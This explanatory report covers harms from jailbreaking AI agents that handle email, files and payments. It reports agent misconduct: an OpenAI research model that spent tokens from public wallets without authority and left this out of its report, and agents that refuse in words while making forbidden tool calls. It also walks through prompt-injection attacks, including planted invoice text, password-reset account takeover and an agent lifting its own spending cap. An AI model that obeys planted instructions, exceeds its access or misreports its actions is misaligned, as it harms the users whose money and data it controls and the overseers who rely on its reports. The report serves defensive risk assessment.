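# Harms from jailbreaking AI agents that have access to tools, email, files or payments

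## What a jailbroken agent is and who may be giving it orders

An AI agent is a language model that can act through software. It can send an email, change a file, run a command or pay a bill, while a plain chatbot can only write text. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its safety training or its provider's rules would have it refuse. People have jailbroken chatbots since the early releases of ChatGPT, and the usual result was text the developer did not want. Jailbreaking an agent can result in a payment, a deleted folder or a copy of somebody's mailbox. The severity of the harm depends on what software the agent can reach and who is directing it.

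### From chatbot to agent

An agent is a language model run in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's agent for writing software. A program puts the user's request into a prompt, the text that goes to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request for other software to do something. If it returns a tool call, the program carries it out, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model returns a final answer, which can take hundreds of tool calls for a single request.

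The program around the model is called the scaffold (Bolin calls it the "harness"). It gives the model its tools, and sometimes a memory or sub-agents to hand work to. It can also use credentials, which are passwords, keys or tokens that let whoever holds them act as an account. An important kind here is the API key, which lets software use a paid service, usually the AI model itself.

Suppose a bookkeeper at a small firm asks her agent to find the roofer's invoice, pay it and email him a receipt.

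1. The scaffold sends the model her request, with a list of the tools on offer: search the mailbox, open an attachment, make a payment, send an email.
2. The model returns a tool call to search the mailbox for the roofer's name. The scaffold runs the search, using the token she granted when she connected her mailbox, and adds the matching emails to the prompt.
3. The model returns a call to open an attachment. The text of the invoice goes into the prompt too, with its amount and bank details.
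4. The model returns a payment call with that amount and those details. The scaffold passes it to the payment service under the firm's credential. A cautious scaffold asks her to approve it first.
5. The confirmation comes back, and the model returns a call to email the receipt from her address.
6. The model returns a short message that the job is done. There is no tool call left to run, so the loop ends.

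The model ran five times and produced only text. The scaffold did the searching, paying and sending in the bookkeeper's name, so to the bank the payment was the firm's own. The bookkeeper may see only the closing message, which is the model's description of the job rather than a log of what was done.

Codex has a sandbox that restricts which files and network addresses a command can touch, but it covers only the command-line tool that comes with Codex. Tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits. Codex also sends the conversation so far with each query, including tool calls and results, so the company that hosts the model receives a fairly full account of what the agent is doing. However, Bolin explains that OpenAI does not store the data of customers who have opted for "zero data retention", which leaves less evidence for anyone looking for misuse afterward.

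### Jailbreaks, and why refusal training can fail

Most definitions of jailbreaking date from the era of chatbots. The glossary of *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it as writing prompts that bypass safeguards so that a system produces harmful content, such as instructions for building weapons. The US standards institute NIST uses a broader term that fits agents better, *misuse enablement*, which covers any circumvention of the technical restrictions that an AI system's owner has put on its use.

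Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LITMUS*, a set of safety tests for agents, distinguish content jailbreaks, which get a model to write harmful text, from behaviour jailbreaks, which get an agent to carry out a dangerous operation through its tools. Testers judge the first by reading the text and the second by looking at what changed on the computer. The researchers add that the harm from text is often reversible while the harm from actions frequently is not. That contrast seems too simple, because nobody can take back weapon instructions once they are public, and a firm with good backups can restore a deleted folder. It is probably better to ask whether each tool's effects can be undone. A bank may be able to recall a payment, for example, but nobody can recall data that has already been sent outside the organisation.

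Refusal can fail because it is one trained tendency among many in the same model. Developers reward a model for declining examples of harmful requests, but they train it much more extensively to follow instructions and be useful, and the two aims can conflict. An input that makes declining look like a failure to help can lead the model to comply. Refusal can also fail because its training covers a much narrower range of situations than the text from which the model learns its abilities. A request may therefore arrive in a form the model can handle but has never learned to decline. This problem is probably worse for agents, since a harmful step in a long task can look like ordinary office work. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which safety in text did not transfer to safety in tool calls.

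The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful request categories, in every system it tested. It also found that discovering one takes experts longer than it used to for some models and categories of request. The added time keeps out casual users more than determined ones.

### Four ways an agent comes to serve a wrongdoer

A jailbreak by its own user is only one way an agent can end up working for someone it should not. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) point out in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* that a single agent run can contain text from many people, each of whom steers what the agent does next. Someone may also have stolen the account, or be running a model that no longer refuses anything.

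| What happens | Whose accounts do the damage | Who pays for the model | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user jailbreaks the agent | The user's own, or those of the firm that runs the agent | The user or that firm | The AI provider; the firm; the victim |
| A thief uses a stolen account or API key | The owner's, if the agent has access to them; otherwise the thief's | The owner of the account or key | The owner, from the bill or the history; the AI provider, from a change in use |
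| Someone plants instructions in what the agent reads | The innocent user's | The innocent user | The user; the bank or email service; the AI provider |
| Someone runs an open-weight model without its refusals | The wrongdoer's, and any the wrongdoer breaks into | The wrongdoer | The victim and the services the agent touches; perhaps a cloud host |

**The user jailbreaks the agent.** The provider of a hosted model is well placed to notice this, because the whole conversation passes through its computers, and it can often trace the account to a name or a payment card. The jailbreak may put someone else's accounts at risk. For example, a customer who persuades a shop's service agent to give a refund that the shop's rules forbid is spending the shop's money, and the shop also pays for the model.

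**A thief uses a stolen account or API key.** An API key alone lets the thief use the model at the owner's expense, and criminals trade in such keys. The thief supplies the scaffold and tools, and the agent acts from machines the thief owns or controls. Stealing a login to somebody's working agent is worse for its owner, because it also gives the thief access to the connected mailbox, files and payment service. Either way, the provider sees a valid credential from an existing customer. Codex, for instance, attaches an authorisation header to its requests, but a valid header doesn't show who is using it. The model can still refuse the thief's requests, so the thief may also need a jailbreak.

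**Someone plants instructions in what the agent reads.** NIST defines this attack, *prompt injection*, as one that exploits the joining of untrusted input to a prompt written by someone more trusted, such as the application's designer. For example, a forged invoice from the roofer might contain a sentence written for the agent, which the scaffold adds to the prompt with everything else. Prompts carry labels for how much weight each part should have, but they only help if the model follows them. Refusal training doesn't help much, because paying an invoice is not something a model should refuse to do. The problem is that the bookkeeper never asked for this payment, and seeing that requires comparing the tool call with her request.

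Developers have made progress against planted instructions. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reports that success rates for prompt injection fell during 2025, but that sophisticated attackers could still get past safeguards around half of the time when they had ten attempts. If each attempt had the same independent chance of working, that chance would be about 7%. Real attempts are not independent, since attackers learn from the ones that fail, but the calculation shows how an attacker who keeps trying can often get past a defence that stops most single attempts.

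**Someone runs an open-weight model without its refusals.** An open-weight model is one whose files anyone can download and run. Bengio and colleagues explain that malicious users can retrain such a model to undo its safety training, or remove code meant to prevent harmful uses. Whoever runs the model also writes its standing instructions and its scaffold, and can sometimes override the refusals without changing the model. The developer cannot withdraw a release. Hosting sites can take copies down, which deters casual users, but anyone who kept a copy still has it. The wrongdoer pays for the computing and nobody at an AI company reads the traffic, so the victims are likely to be the first to notice.

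The added danger from open-weight models depends on how capable they are. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best are less than a year behind the leading closed models. However, OpenAI reported that versions of its own open-weight models that it had deliberately retrained for harm did not reach its high capability thresholds. Someone who stole a closed model's files would have a more capable model with just as little supervision, though Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025.

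In the narrow sense, only the user's own jailbreak counts as a jailbreak, but the term is also used more loosely. Zhang and colleagues, for example, use "behaviour jailbreaks" to cover both cases where the user misleads the agent and cases where the agent opens a file or web page containing the harmful instruction. Who gives the orders matters because the remedies differ. Cancelling a stolen key stops the thief but does nothing about planted instructions. Better refusal training may stop a dishonest user, though it has no effect on someone who has removed it. A report that "a jailbroken agent" emptied an account therefore doesn't show who gave the orders or who could have stopped it.

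### The stages of a computer attack

Much of the useful vocabulary for describing an agent's part in a break-in comes from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques kept by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. MITRE (2026) says the catalogue is based on real-world observations. A tactic is the attacker's reason for an action, such as getting hold of passwords, and a technique is a way of achieving it. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October, the part covering organisations' computer systems has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques.

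Five stages come up again and again in accounts of attacks:

- Reconnaissance: the attacker gathers information for planning what comes later.
- First access, which MITRE lists as Initial Access: the attacker gets into the network.
- Lateral movement: the attacker goes from one compromised machine or account to others in the same network.
- Exfiltration: the attacker copies data out of the victim's systems.
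- Extortion: the attacker demands money, for instance by locking the victim's files and threatening to publish what was stolen.

ATT&CK places extortion under MITRE's *Financial Theft*, a technique within the tactic Impact, rather than giving it its own tactic. Impact covers manipulating, interrupting or destroying a victim's systems and data. Tactic names also change between versions. MITRE split the old tactic Defense Evasion into Stealth (hiding one's actions) and Defense Impairment (breaking the security tools), as its *Updates* (2026) for April show. Zhang and colleagues still use the old name for 15 of their test cases, so counts from different years are not always comparable.

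An attack need not go through every stage on the list. An outsider breaking into a company may need most of them, and each one gives defenders a chance to notice. Someone who takes over the bookkeeper's agent already has access to her mailbox and the firm's payment service. One forged invoice can lead to a false payment without any lateral movement. Defenders who wait for the early stages of a classic break-in could miss the attack.

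### Recall and false-positive rate

Because refusals fail, providers and firms add a monitor, a second system that reads an agent's requests and actions and flags or blocks misuse. Two numbers describe how well it works: recall, the share of misuse it flags, and the false-positive rate, the share of legitimate use it flags.

If a service runs 10,000 agent tasks in a day and 10 are misuse, a monitor with 90% recall catches 9 of them. With a false-positive rate of 1%, the monitor also flags about 100 of the 9,990 legitimate tasks, so a reviewer finds misuse in about one of every twelve flagged tasks. With a false-positive rate of 10%, it flags 999 legitimate tasks, and the reviewer finds misuse in fewer than one in a hundred.

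A monitor can always reach 100% recall by flagging everything, so a recall figure means little without the false-positive rate. Pramod and colleagues therefore require a false-positive rate under 10% and measure how much misuse a monitor catches within that limit. This is a reasonable way to compare monitors on a test set where harmful runs are common. But in a service like the one above, where one task in a thousand is misuse, a 10% rate would overwhelm reviewers with about 100 false alarms for each real case.

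## Estimating the damage from the access an agent has

A monitor with 90% recall misses one misuse in ten, and the damage from each miss depends on what the agent could reach. The agent's owner can estimate that damage in advance, without guessing how clever an attacker will be, by listing the settings, accounts and credentials that determine the agent's access.

### Taking the inventory

1. List every tool that the scaffold offers the model.
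2. For each tool, note what it can read, change, send or spend.
3. Follow each credential to whatever else it opens, then do the same for the accounts behind it.
4. Ask how fast the agent can act, and how soon someone would notice and stop it.
5. Ask what somebody could undo afterwards.

The list should include tools that the current task doesn't need. According to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025), an agent typically has the same access to all of its tools whatever the task. A bookkeeper who asks her agent to pay one roofer's invoice has probably given it the power to pay any invoice. An ordinary app is limited to its own part of the file system by a policy that a developer wrote, but an agent often has only a user who describes the task in plain language and may know nothing about security.

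Her inventory might look like this (the answers are invented):

| Tool | What it can do | What else it opens | When someone would notice | What she could undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search mail and open attachments | Read ten years of correspondence | Any account that sends password resets to her address | Perhaps never | Nothing, once a copy has left |
| Send email | Write to clients and suppliers as the firm | Whatever the recipients will do on the firm's word | When a recipient phones to ask | Little, beyond sending a correction |
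| Make a payment | Spend up to the account's limit | Nothing directly | At the next look at the bank balance | Some of it, if the bank hears in time |

The third column is the easiest to leave incomplete, partly because access can spread between agents that appear separate. Ancell (2026), in *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack*, reported that an agent had exposed a chief executive's bank balances and spending in his firm's internal chat after agents shared one cloud computer. An inventory that treated each agent separately could easily have missed this risk. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) covers the same problem in large organisations, where permissions spread over many agents may combine across departments. It proposes looking for risky combinations at the design stage.

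### Email

An agent that can read a mailbox can read whatever the owner and her correspondents have put there, such as contracts, tax returns and medical letters. A few searches may be enough to copy the valuable part, so the agent's speed hardly matters. Whole mailboxes are also worth stealing, and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group that stole them.

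Other services send password resets to the user's mailbox. In *I-HITL*, Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026) gave agents a browser and access to a user's email, but no login for the user's Amazon account, and showed that planted instructions could still lead an agent to take over the account. In one full run, the agent bought a $500 camera for delivery to an address the researchers had chosen. The inventory entry for "read email" therefore has to cover every account that accepts an emailed code as proof of identity.

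An attacker who jailbreaks an agent with permission to send email can write to people as the agent's owner. Criminals already pose as a trusted business contact, or take over that contact's account, and ask for a payment. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center put losses from this fraud, called *business email compromise*, at $3 billion for 2025, second only to investment fraud. An agent that can send from a real mailbox already has the access those criminals have to work to get. So far the FBI has tied a little over $30 million of the losses, or about 1%, to AI, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. The bureau warned that its AI figures could be too low, and victims often can't tell whether a machine wrote the message.

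### Files

If an agent can read a file that holds a password or an API key, the potential damage includes everything an attacker could do with that credential. Anthropic describes criminals who went from one stolen developer token to full administrative control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. A damage estimate based only on the files the token's owner worked on would have been too low by orders of magnitude.

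Rules about which files an agent may open can also have gaps. Breckenridge and colleagues tested a coding agent whose settings barred it from reading a file of credentials. With seven of the ten models tested, planted instructions led the agent to extract a secret from the file at least once, because the rule blocked only one way of reading it.

An agent that can write files can also delete or corrupt them, and the owner can restore them only if a good copy exists somewhere the agent can't reach.

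### Payments

Damage from access to payments is the easiest to estimate, and the main uncertainty is how much of the money comes back. In 2025, the FBI's recovery team handled 3,900 incidents involving $1.16 billion in attempted theft, an average of about $300,000 each, and froze $679 million, or 58%, according to Security Point Break (2026). A firm may recover less than 58% of its own losses, because the figure covers only cases that reached the team and frozen money must still be returned to its owner.

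Agents may also make payments that are harder to recover. x402 is an open standard that lets software pay for an online service when requesting it. These payments are often in USDC, a digital currency pegged to the dollar. No bank can recall them, although the currency's issuer can sometimes freeze the funds.

*Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026) explains why this kind of fraud is hard to spot. Banks can often catch a stolen card because someone unusual is using it. When an agent makes a bad payment, it is authorized to use the credential, so identity checks find nothing wrong. Under x402, every buyer pays before delivery, so a demand for money up front is not the warning sign it is in many other settings. Overcharging, billing twice and similar tricks are familiar from card payments, but automated sellers can now try them at machine speed.

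### When two kinds of access combine

Adding up the damage an agent could do with each tool in an inventory can badly understate the total. Breckenridge and colleagues gave an agent access to a user's email and a digital wallet with a $10 spending cap. With email alone, the agent couldn't spend anything, and with the wallet alone it could spend only $10. With both, the agent followed instructions planted in the email, removed its own cap and sent $1,000 to an address the researchers controlled. Circle, the wallet's provider, protected the cap with a code emailed to the owner, which the agent could read.

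So an estimate of the damage should consider the protections a tool controls as well as what it can access directly. Email controls access to many other accounts. Similarly, access to private files does more harm if the agent also has a tool that can send data out, and access to a server's files does more harm if the same credential can also delete the backups.

The danger varied widely between models. The researchers ran each attack 50 times on each of ten small-to-medium models released between April and July 2026. The attack that removed the cap worked at least once on seven models, and the account takeover worked at least once on five. None of the attacks worked on the Claude models, the more advanced GPT and Gemini models mostly held up better than the weaker ones, and the Qwen and DeepSeek models were the most vulnerable. All of the agents were instructed to ignore orders that arrived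 through their tools. The researchers used the same attack on all ten models in each setting, so someone who tailored an attack to one model might do better. For safety, they stopped most runs once the agent had got past the control. The $1,000 transfer and the camera result each come from a single full run.

### Fraud cases involving agents

No public report found so far describes a jailbroken agent spending a victim's money. The lack of reports is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because bank statements don't show what software made a payment.

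The nearest case did not involve an attacker. In June 2026 OpenAI asked an internal research model to get a crypto trading app running on a test network, where transactions carry small fees. The model had no funds for the fees, so it looked for wallets whose recovery phrases were public, found one with enough test tokens and used them to pay. Grigera Naón (2026), in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds*, notes that the tokens had little real-world value but that the model had no authority to spend them. The model also left the spending out of its final report. OpenAI discovered it 91 days later, on 25 September, during an audit of earlier runs. The delay suggests that "time until stopped" can be long even when the company has the logs.

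People are trying to manipulate AI agents that can make payments. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the security firm Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to make visiting agents send crypto payments. The report is evidence of these attempts, but it doesn't establish that anyone lost money.

The best-documented fraud in which AI did much of the work needed no payment tool. Anthropic found that an app studio in China had used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and then to pose as the people on them. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 invented personas talked with at least 25,000 users and sent about 2.36 million messages, or roughly 7,000 an hour. The apps advertised their service as fully human. The studio also used hired people, about one for every three personas, for tasks the AI couldn't do, such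 as live video calls. Users bought coins to keep the conversation going.

The victims made the payments themselves, so a limit on the agent's spending would not have protected them. It is also doubtful that this was a jailbreak, because the studio's standing instructions read like those of an ordinary role-play product and no single conversation showed the deception or the charges. Claude stayed in character in nearly all the exchanges Anthropic sampled, including some with users who disclosed serious illness. Anthropic gives no figure for the money lost.

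Anthropic also describes a Russian-speaking criminal operation that automatically opened accounts at exchanges and marketplaces, got them through identity checks and stored them for later. A limit on each account doesn't cap the total damage from such an operation, because a criminal with two hundred accounts can use the full limit on every one.

### Tests of agents that can pay

Because there are so few cases, most of the evidence on how often payment agents fail comes from experiments. *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) replayed 4,371 attacks against 14 models in a simulated bank. People had written the attacks during a public contest, where they tried to trick a payment agent for a share of $6,500 in prizes. In the set-ups where policy allowed some recipients and forbade others, the models on their own paid a forbidden recipient in 140 of 76,842 runs, or about 0.2%.

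Uchibeke then placed a fixed check between the model and the payment tool. It compared each payment with a written policy, without using the conversation. Across 69,297 runs, no money went to a forbidden recipient, while 25,370 runs still made a payment that the policy allowed. The models attempted payments about equally often with and without the check, so it worked by blocking bad payments rather than by making the models more careful.

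Uchibeke's company makes the check, which is a reason for caution. The experiment contained only attacks, so it can't show how often the check would block an honest customer. Even a payment to an approved recipient may not be owed. The 0.2% is an average of very uneven results. The 140 failures came from just 24 of 790 attacking sessions, one session produced 67 of them, and five of the 14 models never failed. An attack that beat one model usually didn't work on the next.

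A list of approved recipients does little to stop an agent from buying something the user didn't ask for from a real shop. In *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) tested shopping agents that used Google's payment protocol and found that text in a product description could steer them. Their three attacks succeeded 90%, 56% and 73.3% of the time. One switched the agent from a cheaper item to a more expensive one, and another got it to fetch a different user's payment credentials. The agents ran on small Gemini models, the default in the protocol's sample code, but the same weakness appeared across seventeen Google models.

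The gap between 0.2% and 90% shows that a success rate from one test is of little use outside that test. Persuading an agent to send money to a stranger is hard, at least with recent models and the attacks used in contests. It looks much easier to convince an agent that the more expensive of two products is the better match, though each successful attack causes a smaller loss.

The wording of the user's own request matters as well. *Who Pays the Price?* (2026) tested shopping agents with requests that let them complete a purchase using the account's default details and described the task as urgent. Removing either element lowered the attackers' success rate, by about 12 percentage points in one case and 17 in the other. Giving an agent more discretion can let an attacker misdirect it further while it still follows the user's instructions.

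As the OpenAI case showed, an agent's own report isn't enough to establish what it spent. *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026) therefore requires an expense report and checks it against the transactions. It covers 960 runs, with purchases in real USDC, and 26 of its 80 payment tasks centre on adversarial transactions. An agent's owner could do the same by checking its reports against bank records.

### Putting a figure on it

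The answers from the inventory go into a formula:

> loss = sum over actions of: min(rate × time until stopped, permitted number) × loss per action × share not recovered

The rate is how many actions of one kind the agent can take in an hour, and the permitted number is how many a hard limit allows. "Min" means the smaller of the two, because the damage ends when someone stops the agent or when it hits the limit, whichever comes first. The sum covers every kind of action in the inventory.

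In this invented example, someone jailbreaks an agent that can make payments of $5,000, and it makes one every two minutes. Three hours pass before anyone stops it, by which time it has made 90 payments worth $450,000. The bank recovers 40% of the money, so the firm loses $270,000. The table varies one or two of these assumptions at a time.

| Invented case | Payments | Money sent | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
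| No cap, stopped after three hours | 90 | $450,000 | $270,000 |
| No cap, stopped after ten minutes | 5 | $25,000 | $15,000 |
| $10,000 daily cap, stopped after three hours | 2 | $10,000 | $6,000 |
| $10,000 daily cap, stopped after ten minutes | 2 | $10,000 | $6,000 |
| $10,000 daily cap, stopped after 91 days | 182 | $910,000 | $546,000 |

With the cap in place, the firm loses the same amount whether it stops the agent after ten minutes or three hours, because the agent hits the limit within ten minutes. But the cap resets daily, so if the firm took as long to notice as OpenAI did, it would lose twice as much as it would in three hours without a cap. The firm still needs to detect the attack, though the cap gives it more time to do so.

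The example assumes 40% recovery in every case, which probably understates the benefit of fast detection. Banks have a better chance of recalling a payment sent five minutes ago than one sent this morning, so the actual loss in the ten-minute case is likely below $15,000.

Multiplying the loss by the chance of a successful jailbreak gives the expected loss. If the firm puts that chance at 2% a year, it should expect to lose $5,400 a year without the cap and $120 with it, assuming somebody stops the agent within three hours. The expected loss helps a firm decide how much to spend on protection, but the chance of a jailbreak is by far the least certain number in the calculation. Uchibeke's 0.2% is a rate per attempt, averaged over models that differed widely, and an attacker can make many attempts. A small firm that couldn't survive losing $270,000 should give that figure more weight than the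 $5,400.

Some entries can't be converted to dollars. Copying the firm's correspondence may take one action, none of it can be recovered, and the loss per action could be anything from nothing to the end of the business. It seems better to give such entries a range, or list them beside the total, than to invent a price just to complete the total.

### Limits that reduce the loss, and what they cost

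An instruction telling the agent to spend no more than $10,000 does not count as a cap in the formula, because a prompt can't enforce the limit. According to *SafeClawBench* (Tian, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a prompt can tell a model to refuse or to check first, but it can't enforce file permissions, network restrictions or human approval. The paper concludes that irreversible actions and tools that hold secrets still need controls in the software around the model.

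**Narrow permissions** remove actions from the sum or reduce the damage each one can do. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists the levels at which an owner can narrow them. In the bookkeeper's case, the scaffold could hide tools unrelated to invoices and offer the payment tool only once there is an invoice to pay. It could also fix the payee and the amount, show the model the invoice without the rest of the mailbox, and withhold the payment tool from any sub-agent that reads attachments.

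Limiting an agent's access to what a task needs makes some legitimate tasks fail, adds questions for the user and causes some delay. Somebody also has to work out what the task needs, which is often ambiguous, and a manipulated request may ask for more than the user intended. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* adds that this approach suits agents whose tools each have a clear meaning, but fits poorly with agents that operate a whole browser or computer, where one tool, the mouse, can do almost anything.

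**Short-lived credentials** limit the time until an attack is stopped, at least when a thief has copied the credential. A copy of a one-hour token stops working within the hour. The drawback is mostly inconvenience, since long tasks fail if a credential expires partway through. A thief can get around the limit if the credential has broad enough powers to create others. Anthropic found criminals creating new keys and sessions inside victims' accounts so that they would keep their access after any password change. Expiry also doesn't stop a jailbroken agent that can renew its own token.

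Spending caps and lists of approved payees determine how much damage an agent's permissions allow. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues for putting hard limits as close to the wallet as possible, including caps, time windows, approved counterparties and a way to revoke access in an emergency. For judging whether a purchase makes sense, it recommends thresholds and referral to a person. Hard limits are quick to check (Uchibeke reports a median of 53 milliseconds for one check), but they can block legitimate payments, such as one to a new roofer who isn't on the list or a $12,000 roofing bill that exceeds the cap. The cap in the wallet experiment failed because the agent could change it. Circle has since added a warning to its documentation against giving these agents access to email.

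**Human approval** can bring the permitted number down to whatever a person will agree to. But ninety payments would mean ninety approval requests, and few people would read the last as carefully as the first. Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, found that none of the seven agent runtimes they could measure limits floods of approval requests within a run.

An approval that seems to come from a person may also have come from the agent. Breckenridge and colleagues model this mathematically with a person, a service such as a bank, and the computer on which the agent runs. They prove that in the worst case, where the agent controls the computer completely, no protocol between just those parties can guarantee that a human gave the approval. Whatever the person sends has to pass through the computer, so the agent can send the same thing itself and the service can't tell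 the difference.

The guarantee requires the person to approve requests on a device outside the agent's control, such as a phone or a hardware wallet. The device also has to prove that it generated its own keys, which common authenticator apps generally don't do. The researchers built a working prototype that asks for a button press or a fingerprint on a separate device. They assume an agent with more power than most owners face today, but their own attacks succeeded without that assumption. At a minimum, an approval request should never arrive anywhere the agent can read or click.

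**Delayed payment** raises the share recovered. If every payment in the invented example waited 24 hours before leaving the bank, and someone noticed the problem within three hours, the firm could cancel all 90 payments and lose nothing. Suppliers would get their money a day later, which many firms could accept. But the delay only helps if someone checks the queue before the payments leave. Delays also don't suit services under x402, where the seller delivers only after the buyer has paid.

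Backups can reverse damage to files, roughly as a recall can reverse a payment. They require storage and occasional restore tests, and they don't help with data that someone has copied. An attacker who can write to the backups can also ruin them. Anthropic describes a French-speaking hacktivist who poisoned a victim's backups so that restoring them would have brought the infection back. At least one copy should therefore require a credential that the agent has never held.

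### Standards for payments and permissions

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is designed to build some of these controls into the payment itself. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) describes an AP2 purchase that involves four agents. A shopping agent takes the user's request, a merchant's agent offers products and prices, a credentials provider supplies the payment details, and the merchant's payment processor verifies and completes the transaction. AP2 records the agreed cart and payment in digitally signed *mandates*, so any later tampering can be detected.

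Aviv (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, found that version 0.2 of the protocol fixes some of the known problems of version 0.1. But the mandates still don't protect the messages between agents and the tool call results that shape a purchase before anyone signs it. The carts that Louck and colleagues manipulated in their tests, for example, passed every check in the protocol.

Louck and colleagues propose tying each request for payment credentials to the session that made it, and each item in the cart to the listing that the agent saw. This doesn't catch the switch to a more expensive product, because the cart still matches the listing. In that case, their defence relies on asking the user to confirm the spending. In terms of the formula, AP2 probably helps with some kinds of theft, and with recovery, because a signed record is good evidence in a dispute. It does much less to reduce the chance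 that the agent decides wrongly.

x402 has a narrower job and has had trouble with it. *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (2026) demonstrates cheap attacks that end either with a seller who delivers and gets no money or with a buyer who pays and gets nothing. An estimate for an agent that uses x402 should therefore include losses on purchases that the owner really did want.

Standards for permissions in general seem less settled. The check that Uchibeke tested follows a published specification, the Open Agent Passport, which defines how software should authorise an agent's action before it happens. But *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* says the field has no agreed way to evaluate limits on permissions. It suggests measuring false denials and the burden on users as well as attacks prevented. Until that is common practice, a vendor can report that its product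 stopped every attack without reporting how much legitimate work it blocked.

### Severity and autonomy

An estimate based on rates and hours may exaggerate the importance of the agent acting on its own. Anthropic calls autonomy and harm "separate axes" and reports that a human directed every step of the operations behind several of the most serious break-ins it saw. Autonomy made operations faster, larger and cheaper, but their severity depended on many other things.

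The objection is correct, and it is a good reason to keep the terms of the formula separate. Autonomy mainly affects the rate of actions. The loss per action and the permitted number of actions depend on access, whoever gives the orders. A criminal who personally directs one transfer of $450,000 does the same damage as an agent that makes 90 smaller transfers adding up to the same amount, and a mailbox only has to be copied once. Slowing an agent down therefore does little to limit the damage if the agent can still empty the account.

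Autonomy has a large effect on how many people get attacked. Anthropic argues that it lowers the cost of an attack while leaving the possible payoff about the same, so targets that were once too small become worthwhile. This makes an attack on the bookkeeper's firm more likely but doesn't change the loss from a successful one. An AI provider adding up the damage across all its customers has to count many more victims, most of them small firms like hers.

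## Testing whether an agent refuses in deed as well as in word

The chance that a jailbreak works is the least certain number in the loss formula. Testers can estimate it by attacking the agent and counting how often the attacks succeed, but they can miscount if they read only the agent's replies. An agent writes its closing message after its tool calls have run. The bookkeeper's agent could therefore email her client list to a stranger and then reply that it can't share client data, and a tester who read only that reply would record a refusal.

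Researchers noticed early on that a model could refuse as a chatbot and comply as an agent. *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2024) compared models with and without a web browser on 100 harmful tasks. GPT-4o complied with 12% of the requests as a chatbot but attempted 74% of the matching tasks as a browser agent, without any jailbreak. After people reworded the requests, the GPT-4o agent attempted 98 of the 100 tasks, and an agent built on o1-preview attempted 63. Part of the increase may come from wording, because the browser tasks included details, such as a recipient's address, that the chat requests left out. The models are also long out of date, so the study is now mainly of historical interest.

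### How to test actions

A test of actions needs a place where the agent can't do real harm and a way to find out what it did. For the bookkeeper's agent, it could go like this:

1. The tester connects the agent to a copy of the mailbox and an imitation payment service, on a computer with no route to the real ones.
2. A program records the starting state, including sent emails, payments, files and settings.
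3. The tester makes the harmful request and logs every tool call until the agent finishes or declines.
4. The program records the state again and compares the two.
5. The tester restores the starting state before the next case.
6. The tester repeats the exercise with a legitimate request that needs the same tools.

Testers use the log to see what the agent attempted and compare the states to see what it achieved. The reset matters because one case can distort the result of another. If the agent deletes the client list in one case, it can't leak the list in the next, and its failure to do so looks like a refusal.

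Kumar's team built 40 imitation websites for 77 of their tasks and watched the agent in person during the other 23, which needed the real internet. Zhang and colleagues went further in LITMUS by running agents on a working Ubuntu system. After each conversation, a program inspected the computer, for example to see whether the firewall was still on, and then undid any changes. Language models judged the results, so the researchers had people check 351 cases. The models had misjudged what happened to the computer in 2% of them and the agent's reply in 4%. The reset failed in about 3%.

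The best legitimate control tasks differ from the harmful ones in only one respect. Wang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Context Lingers*, wrote 192 tasks in pairs, giving the agent the same role, tools and records in both versions. In one pair, the agent prepares aircraft maintenance records. The risky version also asks it to mark a cargo-door defect as deferred before the required signature arrives, while the legitimate version asks it to log that the defect is still open. They checked in advance that the agent could finish the proper work without the unauthorised step. They counted an unauthorised action only if the simulator had carried it out, whatever the agent claimed.

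### When words and actions disagree

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested six models in February 2026 across six regulated fields: pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and infrastructure. Each field had seven misuse scenarios, five of them with jailbreak techniques, and two legitimate tasks. The researchers varied the agent's standing instructions, the wording of the request and the controls on its tools, which gave 17,420 usable runs. They scored the misuse runs on four measures:

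- **Tool-call safe:** the model attempted no forbidden tool call.
- **Text-safe:** its final reply contained a refusal and none of the personal data that the researchers had planted.
- **GAP:** the run was text-safe, but the model attempted a forbidden call.
- **LEAK:** the model attempted a forbidden call and its reply contained planted personal data.

A GAP rate of zero is not reassuring on its own, because a model that never refuses would also score zero.

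Some runs included instructions to check that each action was authorised and to explain any refusal. Even then, in 219 of the roughly 4,500 misuse runs with those instructions, or about 5%, the model refused in words but also made a forbidden call. Every model did this in some runs. The share of refusals that came with a forbidden call is more useful to someone who relies on refusals. With the safety instructions, that share was 1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 31% for DeepSeek V3.2. With instructions that encouraged tool use, it was 79% for GPT-5.2 (211 of 266 refusals).

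Some of these cases are less serious than they sound. A model may fetch a record and then decline to repeat it because it is confidential. By definition, no planted data reached the reply in a GAP run, so the user would learn nothing from the agent, although the query itself might still break the rules. With a payment tool, the same order of events would be much worse, because the money would be gone before the refusal.

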